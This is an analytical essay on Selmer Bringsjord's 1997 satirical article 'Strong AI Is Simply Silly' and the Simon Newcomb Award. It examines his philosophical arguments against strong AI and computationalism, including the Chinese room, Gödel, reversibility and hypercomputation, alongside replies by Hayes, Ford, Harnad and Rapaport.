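# Selmer Bringsjord's "Strong AI Is Simply Silly" (AI Magazine, 1997)

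## What quarrel was the article part of?

"Strong AI Is Simply Silly" is a comic article by Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. It appeared in the spring 1997 issue of AI Magazine (*Vol. 18 No. 1*), the quarterly of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It fills at most two pages, listed as 9 and 10 in researchr's *Journal: AI Magazine*. Its target is strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Bringsjord wrote it in reply to the Simon Newcomb Award, a mock prize that two AI researchers, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, had set up in the same magazine for the silliest published arguments against AI.

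Bringsjord was an unusual target for such a prize because he works in AI himself. His Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute faculty page lists logic-based AI and the philosophical foundations of AI as his main research, and a Global Outlook speaker biography says he builds AI systems and robots based on computational logic. He also holds that computers will never be the intellectual equals of the people who make them, according to *Blues for Deep Blue*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of one of his 1998 essays.

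### Strong AI, weak AI and computationalism

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI holds that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, one that lets psychologists state their hypotheses more precisely and test them more rigorously. Searle had no objection to that. Strong AI holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands and has other mental states. Searle attached a second claim to strong AI, that the program also explains how people think, but most later disputes, including Bringsjord's, are about whether the computer is a mind.

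Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people easily infer that he didn't. Schank's kind of program could also answer "no", using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Believers in strong AI hold that the program understood the story, while believers in weak AI see it as a simulation, perhaps a useful one.

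Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He does not know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He would pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

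The most common answer, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, paper and symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle argued that the system doesn't either. That last step is weak, because a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has. A man does not weigh three pounds, for example, though his brain may. Searle also made a better argument, that the only reason to suppose some subsystem of the man understands Chinese is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough for understanding was the original question.

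A third term, computationalism, is often confused with these two. It is the thesis that all thought is computation, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines strong AI as the thesis that some artificial computation is thought. Neither implies the other. If Schank's program really understands the story of the burnt hamburger, but people understand it through a brain process that is not computation, then strong AI is true and computationalism is false. If people understand the story by computing, but no computation in an artificial machine ever amounts to understanding, then computationalism is true and strong AI is false.

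Strong AI is easily confused with computationalism. The Wilson Quarterly, in its summary of Bringsjord, described proponents of strong AI as people who think that all human thought breaks down into mathematical operations, which is computationalism. The distinction matters here because Bringsjord attacked both views. In the same year as the comic article, Bringsjord and Zenzen (1997) argued in *Cognition is not computation* that computation is reversible and cognition is not. If that argument works, it refutes computationalism, but someone who accepted it would need a further step to conclude that strong AI is false.

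### The Simon Newcomb Award

By the mid-1990s this dispute had been running for about fifteen years, and neither side had been polite. Searle wrote in 1980 that he could hardly imagine how anyone not in the grip of an ideology would find the systems reply plausible. On the other side, Douglas Hofstadter called Searle's paper a "religious diatribe against AI", and Hayes suggested in 1982 that the core of cognitive science could be a careful explanation of "what's really silly" about the Chinese room (both quoted in Hauser 1997, *Searle's Chinese Box*). Hayes had therefore been using the word "silly" for well over a decade when he and Ford made it the basis of a prize.

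Hayes and Ford (1995), in *The Simon Newcomb Awards*, announced that winners would receive a small statue, a "Simon", in a short ceremony. Simon Newcomb (1835–1909) was a celebrated astronomer who argued, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, that manned flight was impossible. In one argument, from a 1901 article, he imagined a man in an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second, held up only by his speed, and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" Hayes and Ford answered "Very carefully" to this question, which Newcomb had meant to be unanswerable.

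The example is well chosen because Newcomb was partly right. A wing produces lift only while air moves over it, so a pilot who stops in mid-air will fall, and landing is the tricky part of flying. But Newcomb mistook a difficulty for an impossibility. Hayes and Ford wanted arguments like this, in which the critic understands a technical point and shows "some, but not enough, insight". Their ideal winner was an eminent scholar from another field, such as philosophy, sociology or mathematics, who was confident because he did not know the subject.

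A nominee also could not win merely by asserting that people have something computers lack, such as intuition, creativity, "postmodern angst" or kindness to animals. Declaring that AI had run out of ideas did not qualify, nor did jeering at its early predictions or at programs that fell short of genius. Nor could a nominee win by warning that success would make the world worse or lower the status of human beings, or by appealing to an intellectual authority, "especially to a continental philosopher". That left specific arguments that reached a conclusion about what machines cannot do. An argument could win only once, unless someone found a significant new variation on it. If an argument's silliness took long to explain, it was perhaps not silly enough, and the best arguments were ones a graduate student in computer science might find hilarious.

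Another rule made only attacks on AI eligible for a Simon, which excluded silly arguments within AI. Hayes and Ford joked that it would be impractical to give an award for every one of those, but the rule meant that an enthusiast could claim anything about thinking machines without risking a Simon. "Strong AI Is Simply Silly" applies the word that Hayes and Ford had reserved for the critics to the view those critics were attacking.

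There were nine nominees in the first year:

- Selmer Bringsjord
- Harry Collins, a sociologist of science
- Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher
- Gerald Edelman, a biologist and Nobel laureate
- Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist
- Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist
- Joseph Rychlak, a clinical psychologist
- John Searle
- Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first stored-program computers

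Wilkes, at least, is unlikely to have misunderstood a basic idea of computer science. Four of the nine nominees won: Dreyfus, Penrose, Rychlak and Searle. Bringsjord did not win, though Hayes and Ford told the losers that the nomination was itself "a high honor".

### Penrose's Gödel argument

The citation for Penrose has the most logic in it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) Penrose revived an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had put forward decades earlier, based on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. For any consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true but that the system cannot prove. Hayes and Ford restate Penrose's use of this in a few lines, which come to the following when the steps are spelled out:

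1. I understand Gödel's proof, so I can see that my own Gödel sentence, if I had one, would be true.
2. If I were merely an algorithm, I would have such a sentence, and in seeing that it was true I would have proved it.
3. No consistent algorithm of this kind can prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. So I am not an algorithm.

They object that the speaker has to assume he is both logically consistent and mathematically omniscient, meaning that he can see the truth of any true mathematical sentence.

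Consistency is the more serious of the two. Call the system S and its Gödel sentence G, which amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent, G is true and S cannot prove it. If S is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, so G is false. Nobody can therefore assert G outright without first knowing that S is consistent. S can prove the conditional "if S is consistent, then G", but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that S is consistent. A person who happened to be S would likewise be able to prove the conditional but not G, even if they understood Gödel's proof.

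Penrose saw that he needed the assumption, and Hayes and Ford credit him with honesty for making it explicit. He based it on a Platonist picture of mathematics, in which mathematical ideas exist in a world of their own and each mathematician has "a direct route to truth". Hayes and Ford commented, "So much for Gödel's second theorem!" A defender of Penrose could say that people know themselves to be consistent through an insight that no formal proof could supply. Perhaps they do, but then the argument assumes that people have a faculty no algorithm has, which is what it was supposed to prove.

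The charge of omniscience is less fair as Hayes and Ford word it. Penrose's argument requires him to see only one mathematical truth, his own Gödel sentence, rather than all of them. Even this is a lot to ask, because nobody knows what algorithm the human mind runs on, if it runs on one, and a Gödel sentence for it would have to encode all its workings. A mathematician who read the sentence might well have no idea whether it was true, and a truth he cannot recognise doesn't count against the view that he is a machine.

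The mockery of Penrose does contain a real rebuttal, though it is only a couple of sentences long and half of it is overstated. The other citations contain much less. Dreyfus received a lifetime achievement award for *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) on the ground that Hayes and Ford could not find a really clear argument in it, which is an insult and leaves nothing to assess. Rychlak had argued that a running program takes on the nature of its hardware, that computer hardware rests on the exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both), and that machines therefore cannot have a human capacity he called "intrinsic oppositionality". Hayes and Ford only quote this and marvel at it. Here the rules of the prize work as intended, because the premise about "or" is plainly wrong. The standard "or" of Boolean algebra is inclusive, and any computer can calculate both kinds.

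Searle's citation is the longest and most revealing. The judges had disagreed over whether the Chinese room deserved a prize, because some felt that an argument which had kept people busy for more than a decade could not be truly silly. The citation does not answer that argument. The judges were decided by a later one, from 1992, in which Searle claimed that any sufficiently complex object is running any program you like under some description, so that the wall behind his back is running the word processor Wordstar. He inferred that programs exist only in the eye of the beholder. Hayes and Ford granted that a programmed computer is, in a sense, only hardware arranged in a suitable way, but complained that he had inflated this "glimmer of insight" into a proof of impossibility. They probably diagnosed the error correctly, but they did not attempt a refutation, which would have to explain what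 makes it true that a laptop is running Wordstar and false that the wall is.

The prize also did not defend everything that critics of AI disliked. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes argued that passing the Turing test is not a sensible goal for AI and that loyalty to it was damaging the field. He was closer to Searle on this than either man's jokes suggest, although Searle objected that the test cannot detect understanding, while Hayes objected that it makes a bad research programme.

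### The 1996 award

*The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award* (Ford and Hayes 1996) opened the second round in volume 17, number 3 of the magazine, on page 13. It now described the prize as an annual one for the silliest published argument attacking AI. Its abstract sounds more embattled than the first announcement. Ford and Hayes wrote that AI might be unique in how often and how virulently people attacked it, and that recent articles had treated the very idea of AI as a cancer in the heart of the culture or had proved "(yet again)" that it was impossible. They thought most such attacks looked ridiculous to anyone with a suitable technical education.

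Bringsjord's words in the 1997 article imply that he was the winner. This is an inference, because the abstract gives neither the winner's name nor the winning argument. It is consistent with his nomination the year before and with Hayes and Ford's statement that they would normally give only one award a year from then on. Which of his arguments they had in mind is uncertain. If he did win, the remark about technical education was an odd one to make about him, because he taught AI for a living, in the same logic-based tradition as Hayes.

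Bringsjord's answer was the first article in the magazine's next spring issue. In their regular column on the last page of the same issue (p. 144), Ford and Hayes published a "medical report" on a disease called infectious symbolophobia.

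## What does the article argue, and does the argument hold?

Bringsjord begins by pretending to be insulted that the judges have given him the award only once, although he says he is "captain of enough silly proofs" to win every year. Apart from this joke, the known extracts contain one short argument, about an imaginary man called Jones.

Bringsjord imagines someone named Jones who offers a precise disproof of a silly proposition. We would call the disproof silly too, Bringsjord says, until we learned that the proposition had real defenders, and then we would cheer Jones on. Bringsjord thinks Strong AI is also a silly proposition, and it does have defenders.

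Disproving a silly claim can be worthwhile if the claim has defenders. For example, Jones might publish a disproof of the claim that any sundial left in the dark stops time throughout the world. It is always night somewhere, so there is always a sundial in the dark, and if the claim were true, time would never pass. But the shadow on a sundial in daylight moves, so time does pass, and the claim is false. The disproof is correct, but Jones would look ridiculous for writing it up as a formal proof if nobody believed the claim. If schools in his country taught the sundial theory, the same disproof would be a public service.

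Applied to Bringsjord himself, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A precise disproof of a silly proposition seems silly if nobody believes the proposition.
2. If people seriously believe it, the same disproof deserves applause.
3. Strong AI is a silly proposition.
4. People seriously believe it.
5. Bringsjord has precise disproofs of it.
6. So his disproofs deserve applause, and the mockery is misplaced.

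The conclusion needs the fifth line, which the story of Jones does not supply, though the boast about "silly proofs" hints at it. The fourth line is plainly true. In *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), Bringsjord names two believers. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had announced four decades earlier that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and create". Bringsjord calls the other, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the "arch-defender of Strong AI".

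### Three meanings of "silly"

The argument's first problem is that the word "silly" changes meaning. The sundial theory is silly because it is obviously false. Jones's disproof is correct, so it can only be silly in the sense that it wasn't worth the effort. Hayes and Ford used the word to mean that an argument was bad. Newcomb's question about how an aeroplane would stop was silly because it rested on a mistake, and nobody complained that the subject was unimportant.

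The Jones example therefore answers the wrong charge. A disproof of the sundial theory is more useful if people believe the theory, but a bad disproof is still bad. Suppose Jones had argued that sundials are heavy, that heavy things cannot affect time, and that the theory is therefore false. This would be a poor argument whether or not anyone believed the theory. It might even do harm if people did, because they could refute it and become more confident. Hayes and Ford thought their nominees' arguments were similarly poor, and the number of people who believe in strong AI has no bearing on whether they were right.

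The Jones story does answer one smaller jibe. In 1996, Ford and Hayes complained that critics had proved AI impossible "(yet again)", partly mocking how often such proofs appeared. Bringsjord can fairly reply that critics keep offering them because people still believe in strong AI.

### Is strong AI silly?

Two of the premises are also in tension. If "silly" means obviously false, then strong AI's having capable defenders is some evidence that it isn't silly. Simon and Dennett, for example, had both thought about minds and computers for decades. We can ignore people who believe the sundial theory because we have overwhelming evidence, apart from Jones's proof, that time passes at night. Searle had hoped his Chinese room would make it just as obvious that running a program is not enough for understanding, but seventeen years later people who knew the argument well still disagreed about it.

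A claim can be obviously false and still have brilliant defenders, though. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. Anyone could see that things move, but mathematicians took some two thousand years to explain clearly what was wrong with his reasoning, and the explanation was worth having. Bringsjord could say that strong AI is a similar case.

The difference is that we can see things move, but we can't see whether a computer has a mind. In the 1998 essay, Bringsjord described the view, which he shares, that a robot's inner life will always be "as empty as a rock's". Nobody asks for proof that rocks don't understand stories, but Schank's program, unlike a rock, could answer questions about a man who walked out on a burnt hamburger. That is why people disagree about the program and not about the rock, and it's a good reason to think strong AI, even if false, is not obviously false.

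In the Jones story, Bringsjord assumes without argument that strong AI is false and asks how we should treat someone who proves it. The article is at most two pages long, which leaves little room for such a proof, and he had published his elsewhere. In a commentary on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Bringsjord wrote that he had proved computationalism false in his book *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992). He added that the proof disposes of a "pontifical complaint" by Hayes and others that a person who carries out a program is not really implementing it. Bringsjord and Hayes had therefore been arguing about the Chinese room since well before the prize existed. Bringsjord and Zenzen's reversibility argument is also directed at computationalism.

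This leaves a gap, because Jones has to disprove the same proposition his opponents believe. In his 1998 essay Bringsjord defined strong AI as computationalism, so a sound refutation of computationalism would also refute strong AI. On Searle's definition, Bringsjord would need a further argument that a computer could not understand by any method of its own.

### The article as satire

The article works much better as satire than as argument. For their Simon Newcomb Award, Hayes and Ford wanted arguments whose silliness needed no explaining. Bringsjord likewise calls strong AI silly and expects his readers to see the joke. Defenders of strong AI could fairly object that ridicule doesn't refute a position, but the same objection applies to the award.

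Whether the parody is funny also depends on the audience. A computer scientist may laugh at the claim that Searle's wall is running Wordstar, but plenty of other people would laugh just as hard at the claim that a program at Yale understood why a man refused to pay for his lunch. We can't tell from either reaction whether the program understood anything. Bringsjord also asks for more prizes, which makes the one he complains about much less objectionable.

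Bringsjord could also fairly object that the prize was for attacks on AI, while his title names only strong AI. He makes the distinction explicit in the 1998 essay, where he counts himself among the "believers in Weak AI" and describes his own work on programs that write stories. A critic who builds AI systems and denies only that they have minds is not much like Newcomb, who said that the machine would never leave the ground. But the comparison is partly fair, because Bringsjord also predicted in that essay that machines would never match the best human storytellers, which is a claim about what they can do.

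Hayes and Ford could reply that they had at least quoted the arguments they laughed at, and that in Penrose's case they had named the assumption that fails. The Jones story doesn't examine any argument for strong AI. Hayes and Ford's rules also excluded simple assertions, and "strong AI is silly" is one, so an attack on AI in this form could not have won a Simon. More importantly, if the parody succeeds, it shows that calling a view silly proves nothing about it, and that applies to strong AI as much as to Bringsjord's proofs. The article can make the award look bad, but it gives believers in strong AI no reason to change their minds.

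### True tests

Bringsjord made a more serious charge around the same time. In *Chess Isn't Tough Enough* (1997), Bringsjord and Lally quote his recent remark that strong AI's survival "may have a lot to do with its avoidance of true tests". They don't give the source in their abstract, though the comic article is a plausible one. Their paper is in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, a collection from a workshop on the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

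The charge matters because it bears on the comparison with Newcomb. When aeroplanes flew, they showed that Newcomb was wrong without anyone having to find the error in his reasoning. Strong AI has had no comparable demonstration. If its supporters have been choosing tests that cannot settle the question, they should not compare their critics to a man whom a test proved wrong.

Bringsjord uses chess as an example of a bad test of whether a machine has a mind. He says Kasparov's play may involve "super-computation", meaning information processing that no ordinary computer can do. But a finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, could play perfect chess, because the game has only finitely many positions and a big enough table could list the best move in each. Kasparov will therefore lose if the engineers are clever enough, whether or not their machine has a mind.

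Nobody could build a perfect chess player by brute force. In MIT Technology Review, Bringsjord assumes about 32 options at each turn, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ for a 40-move game. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and would have needed nearly 10¹¹² seconds to examine them all. Fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Deep Blue won by looking only part of the way ahead and using some knowledge of chess, such as how to keep the king safe.

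Bringsjord is right that winning at chess doesn't show that a machine has a mind. His reason is that a mindless machine could in principle win by looking up its moves in a table. But if that makes chess too easy, it makes every test of limited length too easy, including the "story game" he proposed instead. In that game, a computer and a master storyteller each write a story of under 500 words from the same opening sentence, and the computer wins if a judge can't tell which story is whose. There are only finitely many stories of that length, so a finite-state automaton could win by using a table that held one excellent story for each possible opening sentence. A table could also pass a Turing test with a time limit.

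Bringsjord could answer that chess and stories differ in practice. He points out that computer science undergraduates learn the algorithm for perfect chess, whereas nobody can even imagine an algorithm that would write a good novel. That was reasonable to say in 1998, but it describes what programmers knew how to do. It doesn't establish whether a program that did write a good novel would have a mind.

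It is also unclear what a win in the story game would prove. Bringsjord chose stories because he thought authors have to feel what it is like to be their characters, so a machine would need to be conscious to compete. Yet he was trying to build programs that could create rich characters without having any inner life themselves. If one of them had won, he could have concluded that stories, like chess, don't require consciousness. Supporters of strong AI would then have little reason to play, because a loss would count against their view but a win wouldn't support it.

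This problem is worse for Bringsjord because, in the commentary on Harnad, he agreed that Searle's Chinese room argument refutes computationalism. In the Chinese room, someone gives all the right answers and understands nothing. Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept that no test of answers alone could show that a computer understands, and can hardly blame supporters of strong AI for failing to produce a computer that passes one. Bringsjord can still say that a test might count against strong AI. If people can do something that no computer can do, then no computer has a mind fully equal to ours, though that would leave open whether a computer could have a lesser mind.

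The charge of avoidance has some force against Hayes and Ford, the founders of the award, who wanted to move the Turing test "from the textbooks to the history books". A critic could easily say they were abandoning the test because AI programs kept failing it. Their stated reason was that AI needed a more mature description of its goals. This is a sensible reason for researchers to stop aiming at the test, but it leaves strong AI without its best-known test.

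### The printed reply

Hayes and Ford answered Bringsjord in the same issue. The Knowledge Engineering Review's *From the journals* (1997), a list of new articles in AI journals, includes "Hayes and Ford reply to Bringsjord" directly after his article. The entry gives only the title and the authors' names, so it doesn't show whether they defended strong AI, criticised his proofs or made another joke.

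The reply was probably very short. AI Magazine's contents page does not list it separately. dblp's bibliography, *AI Magazine, Volume 18*, puts Bringsjord's article on pages 9 and 10 and the next article on page 11, so the reply most likely shared Bringsjord's two pages. The bibliography lists no further reply to Bringsjord, by Hayes and Ford or anyone else, in the other three issues of 1997.

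## Which formal arguments stood behind the article, and how were they answered?

The "silly proofs" in Bringsjord's article come from longer, more serious works, mainly his book *What Robots Can and Can't Be* and his 1997 paper with Michael Zenzen on reversibility.

Bringsjord (1994), in *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, summarised the book as two predictions. The first is that AI will keep producing machines that pass ever stronger versions of the Turing test. The second is that the attempt to build a machine that is a person, which he calls the "Person Building Project", will inevitably fail. So a robot might one day talk exactly as a person does without being one. Bringsjord can therefore build AI systems and reject strong AI without contradicting himself. Engineers also can't easily prove him wrong, because a more convincing machine would confirm his first prediction without refuting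 the second.

Bringsjord supports the second prediction by trying to refute the claim that persons are automata, machines that pass from one state to the next by fixed rules. He draws on free will, introspection, Searle and Gödel. He did not accept Penrose's version of the Gödel argument, however, and later published a refutation of it, according to PhilArchive's *Results for 'Bringsjord Selmer'*.

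### Arbitrary realization

One of the book's arguments starts from the fact, which supporters of strong AI usually welcome, that the same program can run on very different hardware. In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, Bennett and Landauer describe a computer made of billiard balls. A ball at a certain place stands for 1, and its absence stands for 0. Fixed mirrors steer the balls into one another, and their paths after colliding give the output. One arrangement of mirrors tests whether a number is prime, and larger arrangements could in principle do anything an electronic computer does.

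If a program is enough for a mind, it should be enough on a billiard table too. With fear of dogs as the example, the arbitrary realization argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that running a certain program is enough to make something afraid of dogs.
2. Billiard balls could run that program, given enough balls and the right mirrors.
3. So the billiard balls would be afraid of dogs.
4. Billiard balls can't be afraid of dogs, however many there are.
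5. So running the program is not enough.

Bennett and Landauer point out that tiny errors in aim would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. This would make the table hard to build, but it does little to weaken the second step, because the argument only requires that the table be possible.

At its crucial fourth step, the argument is weaker than Searle's. The man in the Chinese room can tell us that he doesn't understand Chinese, but the billiard-ball example has no such person to report whether there is fear. The step relies on our finding it absurd that the balls could be afraid. We might find it equally absurd that three pounds of cells could be afraid if we didn't already know that brains can be.

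Marina Brown and Joseph O'Rourke reviewed this part of the book in "Agnosticism about the Arbitrary Realization Argument" (1994). Agnosticism about step four seems right to me, and it is enough to stop the refutation.

It doesn't support strong AI, though. Anyone who believes in strong AI still has to accept that the right arrangement of billiard balls would be afraid of dogs, and some people will reasonably reject strong AI instead.

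### Passing the test by luck

Bringsjord also argued that passing the Turing test does not make a machine a person. In his "argument from serendipity", a machine gives all the right answers by chance. A program that types letters and spaces at random has about a one in 10¹⁴³¹ chance of producing any particular reply of 1,000 characters. Because that chance is not zero, the program could pass, and nobody would think that it was a person or had understood the questions.

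Harnad replied that chimpanzees might write Shakespeare by chance, but that this would not help explain how Shakespeare did it. He preferred a harder test, in which a machine has to do everything a person can do in the world as well as in conversation. He admitted that even this test could give the wrong answer, but said that we have no better basis for judging that other people have minds, since we rarely examine their brains. Bringsjord (1993), in *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems*, denied that a person needs any capacity to sense or move.

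The lucky program shows that passing the test can't guarantee a mind, but passing can still be good evidence of one. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, yet anyone who saw this should conclude that the coin was biased. The argument also doesn't apply to the machines Bringsjord predicted, which would pass repeatedly because their designers had made them good at it.

### Can a robot be wrong about seeming to be in pain?

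The book's argument from introspection does apply to well-designed machines. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, set it out in detail and attacked it in *How minds can be computational systems* (1998). He had presented an earlier version at a symposium with Bringsjord in April 1996, a year before the magazine article.

The argument depends on "hyper-weak incorrigibilism", the principle that, for a certain range of mental states, if you believe that you seem to be in the state, then you necessarily do seem to be in it. It is much harder, for instance, to be wrong about whether you seem to see a ghost than about whether there is one in the room. Bringsjord thinks the principle is true of persons and cannot be true of robots.

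Bringsjord's robot is built with logic-based AI, and its beliefs are formulas stored in its memory. A hardware fault could write the formula for "I seem to be in pain" into that memory when the robot did not seem to be in pain. The robot would then have a kind of false belief that persons can't have, so it would not be a person.

Rapaport replied that seeming to be in pain is simply believing that you are in pain. If so, a robot that believes it seems to be in pain believes that it believes it is in pain. On a simple enough scheme for storing beliefs, the robot would store both beliefs as the same formula, so it could not have one without the other. In discussion, Bringsjord answered with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. In that case, something seems true to a person who does not believe it. Rapaport accepted the example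 but denied that it applied to states like pain.

He also described how Cassie, a program his group had built, would deal with the fault. Cassie stores "I am in pain" separately from "I believe that I am in pain", and its designers could add a rule that it must hold the first whenever it holds the second. With that rule, if a fault inserted the second while Cassie held the belief "I am not in pain", the software would detect the contradiction and Cassie would have to give up one of the beliefs.

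In his simplest and best objection, Rapaport asked why a fault in the brain couldn't do the same thing to us. If it could, persons don't satisfy the principle either. Bringsjord might say that a stray pattern of neurons isn't a real belief, but then it is hard to see why a stray formula in a robot's memory would be one.

Rapaport thought Bringsjord would lose even if he repaired the argument. Both men expected machines to pass the Turing test. Rapaport argued that once machines pass it, we will treat them morally as persons, and our concept of a person will widen to include them, much as the law already counts corporations as persons. He also complained that Bringsjord had never defined "person".

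The prediction may well be right, but the example of corporations weakens it as a reply to Bringsjord. A company can own land and sue people, but nobody infers that it has feelings. If robots became persons in the same way, Bringsjord could accept their new status and still say they had no inner life. Rapaport partly allows for this, since he says it would be wrong to harm such machines even if Bringsjord were right about them.

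### The irreversibility argument

In their 1997 paper, Bringsjord and Zenzen made a quite different argument: computation is reversible, cognition isn't, so cognition isn't computation. They took the first premise from elementary theorems about what machines can compute and supported the second with introspection and physics. They counted consciousness as part of cognition. The argument doesn't depend on the existence of a soul, because they assumed that people are physical things and that a person's mental history is a physical process.

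Here, a computation is reversible if each state it passes through could have come from only one earlier state. Anyone who knew the final state and the rules could then work back to the beginning.

Ordinary computers, by contrast, lose information as they compute. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a computer chip, has two inputs and one output. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 0. An output of 1 therefore tells you both inputs, but an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. When all four pairs of inputs are equally likely, they carry two bits of information and the output carries only about 0.81, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits on average. Addition also loses information. Bennett and Landauer note that someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 4 can't tell whether they were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

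Bennett showed in 1973 that computers don't have to lose information in this way. One method uses the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first input, the control, passes straight through. If the control is 0, the other two inputs pass through as well, and if it is 1, they swap places. To make this gate do the work of an AND gate, use A as the control, and put B and a fixed 0 on the other two lines:

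| A | B | Answer (A AND B) | First extra output | Second extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer column is the same as for an ordinary AND gate, but no two rows now have the same three outputs, so you can always work out the inputs from the outputs. The gate also produces two extra bits that aren't part of the answer. A large calculation would soon fill the computer with these "garbage bits", and erasing them would lose the information again. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer and then run the whole machine backwards, which turns the garbage back into the original input and leaves the copy intact.

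The same trick works for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. At each step, fixed rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters. Suppose that, whether it reads a 0 or a 1, the machine writes 0, moves the same way and enters the same state. After that step, nobody can tell which symbol was there before. But if the machine keeps a history of its steps, it can retrace them, clearing the history as it goes back.

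For every computation there is a reversible one that gives the same answer, but it doesn't follow that every computation is reversible. Bennett and Landauer state that "not all Turing machines are reversible", and Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, says that typical ones "often throw away information about their past". If cognition is irreversible, it could still be a computation.

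This is a serious problem for the argument, and it is uncomfortably close to what Hayes and Ford were looking for. Bennett's theorem is true and surprising, but it is not strong enough to support the argument.

The best defence is that computationalism has to cover the reversible versions as well. If thinking is a computation, there is a reversible machine that goes through the same steps and also keeps a history. If that machine thinks too, some thinking is reversible, which is a contradiction if thinking is irreversible by nature.

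However, the defence needs a much stronger second premise, that nothing that thinks could be reversible. It is no longer enough that human thinking happens to be irreversible. The stronger premise is hard to believe. If a surgeon gave you an implant that recorded every change in your brain in enough detail for someone to work out all its earlier states, you would presumably go on thinking as before.

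Even the original second premise is less secure than it seems, because we learn through introspection only which information we can access. People often can't say how they reached a conclusion, and nobody can unthink a thought at will, but a brain might still keep traces of its earlier states that its owner can't consult. Similarly, someone who reads only the answer from a Fredkin gate never sees the extra outputs.

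Physics provides better evidence that brains are irreversible, but the same evidence applies to computers. Losing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A neuron releases more than a hundred billion times that amount whenever it fires, by Bennett's figures. Electronic computers also release far more than the minimum, so wasted heat can't show that a brain isn't computing.

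Even if the argument succeeded, strong AI could still be true. Rapaport's paper helps to explain why, although he was not writing about reversibility. He thinks computationalism should be only the view that cognition is computable. A computer can calculate how the planets move, but the planets need not be calculating anything themselves, and the same may be true of brains. Rapaport holds that a computer that produced the same results as a brain by following a program would really think.

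Arguments of this kind have persuaded few people. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski reviewed the popular objections to the claim that brains process information and concluded that practically all of them rest on a misreading or an uncharitable reading of it. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, wrote that no proof that cognition is uncomputable had been generally accepted. The irreversibility argument would not have proved cognition uncomputable even if it had worked, because an irreversible process can still be computable by a Turing machine. Bringsjord needed a different argument to show that minds can do more than any computer, and in 2004 he published one, "The modal argument for hypercomputing minds".

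## How did Bringsjord's scepticism develop, and how has it fared?

In their 2004 argument, Bringsjord and the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas start from what human minds could possibly do and draw a conclusion about what minds are. The halting problem is a good example of the kind of task they have in mind. It is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If one could, you could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

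In outline, the argument is:

1. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem.
2. A human mind could possibly solve it.
3. If a human mind is a Turing machine, it could not have been anything else.
4. So a human mind is not a Turing machine.

Bringsjord and Arkoudas conclude that minds hypercompute, meaning that they process information in ways no Turing machine can.

The main objection is to the second line. Being able to imagine a person who answers every halting question correctly doesn't show that such a person is possible, since someone who knows no chemistry can also imagine water with no hydrogen in it. If minds are Turing machines, the imagined person is as impossible as the imagined water. So only someone who already rejects computationalism has good reason to accept the second line. An opponent could equally start from "a human mind could possibly be a Turing machine"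 and conclude, by the same kind of reasoning, that it is one.

The third line is also doubtful, because computationalists usually say that the brain runs a program, and something that runs a program might have been built differently. A laptop could, in some possible world, have had an attachment that solved the halting problem, but that possibility doesn't make the actual laptop a hypercomputer.

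### Stories and the Lovelace test

Bringsjord's predictions are easier to check than his proofs. Besides his forecast about short stories, he predicted in a 1998 MIT Technology Review essay that a story game with no length limit would defeat machines "for centuries to come".

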